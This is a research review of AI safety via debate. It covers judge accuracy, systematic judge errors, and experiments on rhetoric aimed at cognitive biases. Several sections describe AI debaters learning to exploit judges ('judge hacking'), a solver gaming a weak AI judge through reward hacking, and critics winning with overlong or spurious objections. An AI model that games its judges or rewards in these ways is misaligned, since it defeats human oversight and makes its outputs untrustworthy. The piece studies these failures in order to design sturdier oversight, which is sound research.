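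An average of 84% is possible in both situations. Suppose that judges are right 95% of the time in 83% of debates, but only 30% of the time in the rest, because a false answer appeals to nearly everyone. Their average is still 84%, but a majority of three would be right only 86% of the time. Voting would remove most of the mistakes in the easy debates but add some in the hard ones. Carro and colleagues found signs of such shared errors. In groups where most members started with a false belief about the general subject, the majority verdict was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and 41.7% after it, so it was still wrong more often than right.

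The NYU data are more encouraging on this point. Michael and colleagues ran some questions more than once, and verdicts on the same question varied no less (variance 0.15) than verdicts overall (0.13). If certain questions had misled nearly everyone, the variance within questions would have been much lower. However, there were few repeats, and these judges had no strong prior beliefs about the stories.

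The repeats were also separate debates. If three judges read the same debate, their vote could correct one judge's lapse of attention, but not a fault in the debate itself, such as a quotation that the honest debater had left out. To correct that, the supervisors would have to run the debate again with different debaters, which would cost more.

Researchers call a mistake systematic when many judges make it in the same direction on the same kind of case, so averaging across judges does not remove it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible causes, and describes how to design evaluations that reduce such errors as an open problem.

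## The case that stronger debaters will exploit judges' mistakes

One of the NYU authors guessed in an online comment that more careful judges could have raised accuracy in the human debates to at least 90%. That guess applies to the debaters in the experiment, who were students and researchers who argued well but had little chance to study their judges' mistakes. An AI system trained against a judge over thousands of debates would have that chance. When arguing dishonestly, it could then try to cause the kinds of mistakes that look like carelessness in the human debates.

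### How a mistake becomes a target

Reinforcement learning makes a debater more likely to repeat whatever won. The reward depends on the verdict, so a speech that wins because the judge misread it gets the same reward as one that wins on the evidence. Suppose a judge recognizes 95% of false arguments, so that a debater who picks one at random will usually lose. If the debater can try 100 of them on the same judge, and each has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is over 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). During training, a debater can similarly try many arguments, and it becomes more likely to reuse the ones that worked.

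The argument applies only to mistakes that a debater can predict. Debaters can't tailor their speeches to exploit random lapses in a judge's attention, but some of the NYU errors look more predictable. A judge who habitually stops after one round rewards bold opening claims that the opponent never gets to answer, and a judge with a false intuition will probably follow it again when another debater appeals to it.

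Voudouris, Witte and Akata call the exploitation of judges' mistakes "judge hacking" in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). In recursive debate, the debaters break a hard question into smaller ones until they reach something the judge can answer. As Carro and colleagues summarize the argument in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so judges should be assessed on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards rather than on their average performance. By that standard, 84% accuracy is weak evidence of how judges would do once debaters started looking for the 16% of cases they get wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest diverse juries as a remedy, though voting can't remove an error that most of the jurors share.

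### Rhetoric aimed at human judges

The most direct test with people is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, from October 2026. Liu and colleagues prepared 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used rhetoric aimed at a known bias: clinging to the first information received (anchoring), preferring longer answers, mistaking jargon for expertise, or overlooking fallacies. The true side used the rhetoric in half of these debates and the false side used it in the other half, so the researchers could separate its effect from the strength of the case.

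Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. The rhetoric shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002), which is good evidence that rhetoric of this general kind sways people. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The plan assigned only 80 judges to each bias, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably, so the study is poor evidence about which kind of rhetoric sways people most.

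The 8.6 points may overstate what such rhetoric would do in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues first tested each manipulated debate on six AI models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. This filtering makes the sample unrepresentative of persuasive writing in general, but it also resembles training, which keeps only what works on a judge.

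A more serious limit is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same. An opponent who had seen the rhetoric could have pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon, and the theory of debate relies on that kind of reply. The judges also read a finished transcript, so they couldn't ask for clarification or another round. The experiment shows that judges don't reliably discount rhetoric on their own, but not how much of the effect would remain after a good reply.

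These judges were also easier to sway than the NYU judges. They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so their overall accuracy was close to chance, and unsure people are easier to persuade. If the same rhetoric changed the log-odds of a verdict by the same amount for a judge who is normally right 84% of the time, using it on the false side would lower that judge's accuracy by only five or six points.

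The gap between 63% and 41% is larger than the effect of the rhetoric. It may mean that people favour whoever speaks first, which would be another systematic error for a debater to exploit. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could instead reflect which stories were harder. In the NYU debates, both sides opened simultaneously, so neither could gain from speaking first in the first round.

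Some judges may have protected themselves by noticing the manipulation. The 88 who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = .014). However, Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Among those who explained their verdicts, only eight reasoned from inconsistencies in a debater's case. Two of them chose the manipulated side, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight people are too few to settle much, but the difference is consistent with the argument for training judges. Those who focused on physical evidence rather than motive or opportunity, a larger group, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Nobody has yet tested whether telling judges to look for such evidence would make them more accurate.

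### Judges who already believe the false answer

A judge's existing beliefs may be harder to correct than inattention. Unlike the NYU judges, people who supervise AI will often already have views on a question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues compared judges who held mainstream views on subjects such as COVID-19 with judges who held sceptical ones. Debate helped both groups but helped the sceptics less.

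This result counts against the most pessimistic view, that people only accept arguments for what they already think. It also shows that a dishonest debater would have the easiest job with a sceptical judge. The dishonest debater can defend a false belief the judge already holds, while the honest debater has to change the judge's mind in a few short speeches.

The debaters in the experiments by Carro and colleagues did not know what their judges believed. But if most of the judges a debater faced in training shared a misconception, speeches that fitted it would win more often, and training would favour those speeches even if the debater was never told what the judges believed.

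### Whether stronger debaters help the truth

Supporters of debate can reasonably reply that training improves both sides. It helps a dishonest debater find better lies, but it also helps an honest one find better refutations, and the honest debater has the evidence on its side. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, as Irving and colleagues supposed in the original debate proposal, the honest debater should gain more.

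In 2024 Khan and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each speech and keeping the one that an AI model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But choosing among several drafts is weaker optimization than reinforcement learning, and the software checked every quotation, so the dishonest debater could not invent evidence.

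Early models were also bad at arguing for wrong answers, which led the NYU group to drop its pilot debates about coding problems. A judge who isn't fooled by such a model hasn't been tested against the more persuasive debaters that critics of debate worry about.

Later work trains the debaters directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high rewards by exploiting errors in how they are given. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human rater. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the reference answers and stayed unchanged during training.

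In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it, so either could gain only at the other's expense.

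Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between no critic and training on correct answers.

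It matters more that accuracy did not fall afterwards than that it rose by two points. On a task with no known answers, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training just before the model starts to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues also tried an even weaker judge, the model exploited it sooner, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critique made up for the judge's weakness.

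This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a weak judge from a stronger model during training. But in the same paper's preliminary runs, which had no word limit, the critiques grew much longer, though no one had told the critic to be verbose. The critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. Before training, the model could already solve nearly two-thirds of such problems, so many of the critic's wins must have been against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the designers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

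According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar project by Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge, but with a worse result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems, on which the model already had little to learn when training began.

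Together, these experiments support the reply only conditionally. An honest opponent can expose errors that a judge would miss, but it is also under pressure to win and will exploit the judge if that is easier than winning with correct arguments.

Verdicts also depend on how the judge treats the opponent's speech. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* paired AI judges with stronger debaters on code and logic problems, without any training. A critic improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing a wrong answer, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken, often just summarizing the disagreement. Five pairings are too few to establish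 a rule, but the results suggest that an opponent can make a judge less careful.

### What AI judges can show about people

An AI judge can give thousands of verdicts at every stage of training on problems with known answers, so researchers can track how rewards and accuracy diverge. Collecting that many verdicts from human judges would be impractical. The experiments show that models can learn during training to find a judge's weaknesses without being told to look for them, and that fairly simple rules can sometimes limit the damage.

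The Google DeepMind experiments can't show which weaknesses people have, or how quickly a debater would find them. The judge in those experiments never changed, so a trick that worked once would keep working. After many long critiques, a person might grow suspicious, or might be too tired to read another. The judge could also see the whole solution to each mathematics problem, whereas the NYU judges couldn't see the stories.

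Human and AI judges may both be swayed by the length of an argument. Length had the largest estimated effect in the detective study, 11.1 points, although the 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. The NYU limit on speech length happened to guard against this weakness. Other weaknesses, such as a widely held false belief, have no equally simple fix.

The difference between human and AI judges may also shrink in practice. If an AI judge does most of the judging, as Michael and colleagues propose, debaters will train against a judge that makes its own errors as well as any it has learned from human verdicts.

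### Protocols that tolerate some errors

If judges will always make some systematic mistakes, a protocol could be designed to reach the right answer despite them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, lists "good human input" among the conditions debate needs to reward the right behaviour. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks how far a better protocol could relax that condition.

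Irving starts from an ideal procedure, M, that would take too much work to run in full. It splits a hard question into a tree of smaller ones and asks people only the simple questions at the ends of the branches. Debate is a shortcut in which the debaters argue about which branch matters and the judge looks only at that branch. Irving then supposes that people answer at most a fraction ε of the questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which. The goal is a protocol that still gives the right result wherever the errors are.

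Where people make errors matters because debaters help choose the questions. Suppose a tree ends in a million simple questions and people are wrong about only 0.1% of them. They would almost certainly answer a randomly chosen question correctly. But the tree still contains 1,000 questions that they get wrong, and a dishonest debater may need to steer the debate to only one. A more robust procedure would make each conclusion depend on many questions, so that no single wrong answer could decide it. If a conclusion followed the majority of 101 answers, for example, the debater would need 51 wrong ones.

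That protection depends on the judges as well as the protocol, because it assumes that their errors are rare and do not cluster around the same conclusion. If all 101 questions touch on one misconception, it can produce 51 wrong answers as easily as one. Random slips of attention would fit the assumption fairly well, but errors that come from sceptical judges' shared beliefs would not.

Irving acknowledges the difficulty in a comment that divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the full procedure, with every branch explored, would give safe results even if some of the answers were slightly different. The second is whether training debaters leads to one of those results. Systematic bias can make the full procedure unsafe regardless of training, because a complete search through biased answers still reaches a biased conclusion. Irving's example is AI safety research.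 Many organizations plan to have AI systems do this research under human supervision, and people tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If supervisors share that optimism, they could be right about nearly everything else and still approve a scheme that doesn't work.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore offers only a partial remedy, and it depends on the judges' error rate, ε, which nobody has measured. In a reply to the post, Wei Dai asked how to decide what ε should be. The 16% error rate from the NYU experiment can't be used, because researchers chose the questions and the debaters had not trained against the judges. The relevant rate is the one on questions that a skilled dishonest debater would choose, and to measure it, researchers would have to let such a debater search for those questions.
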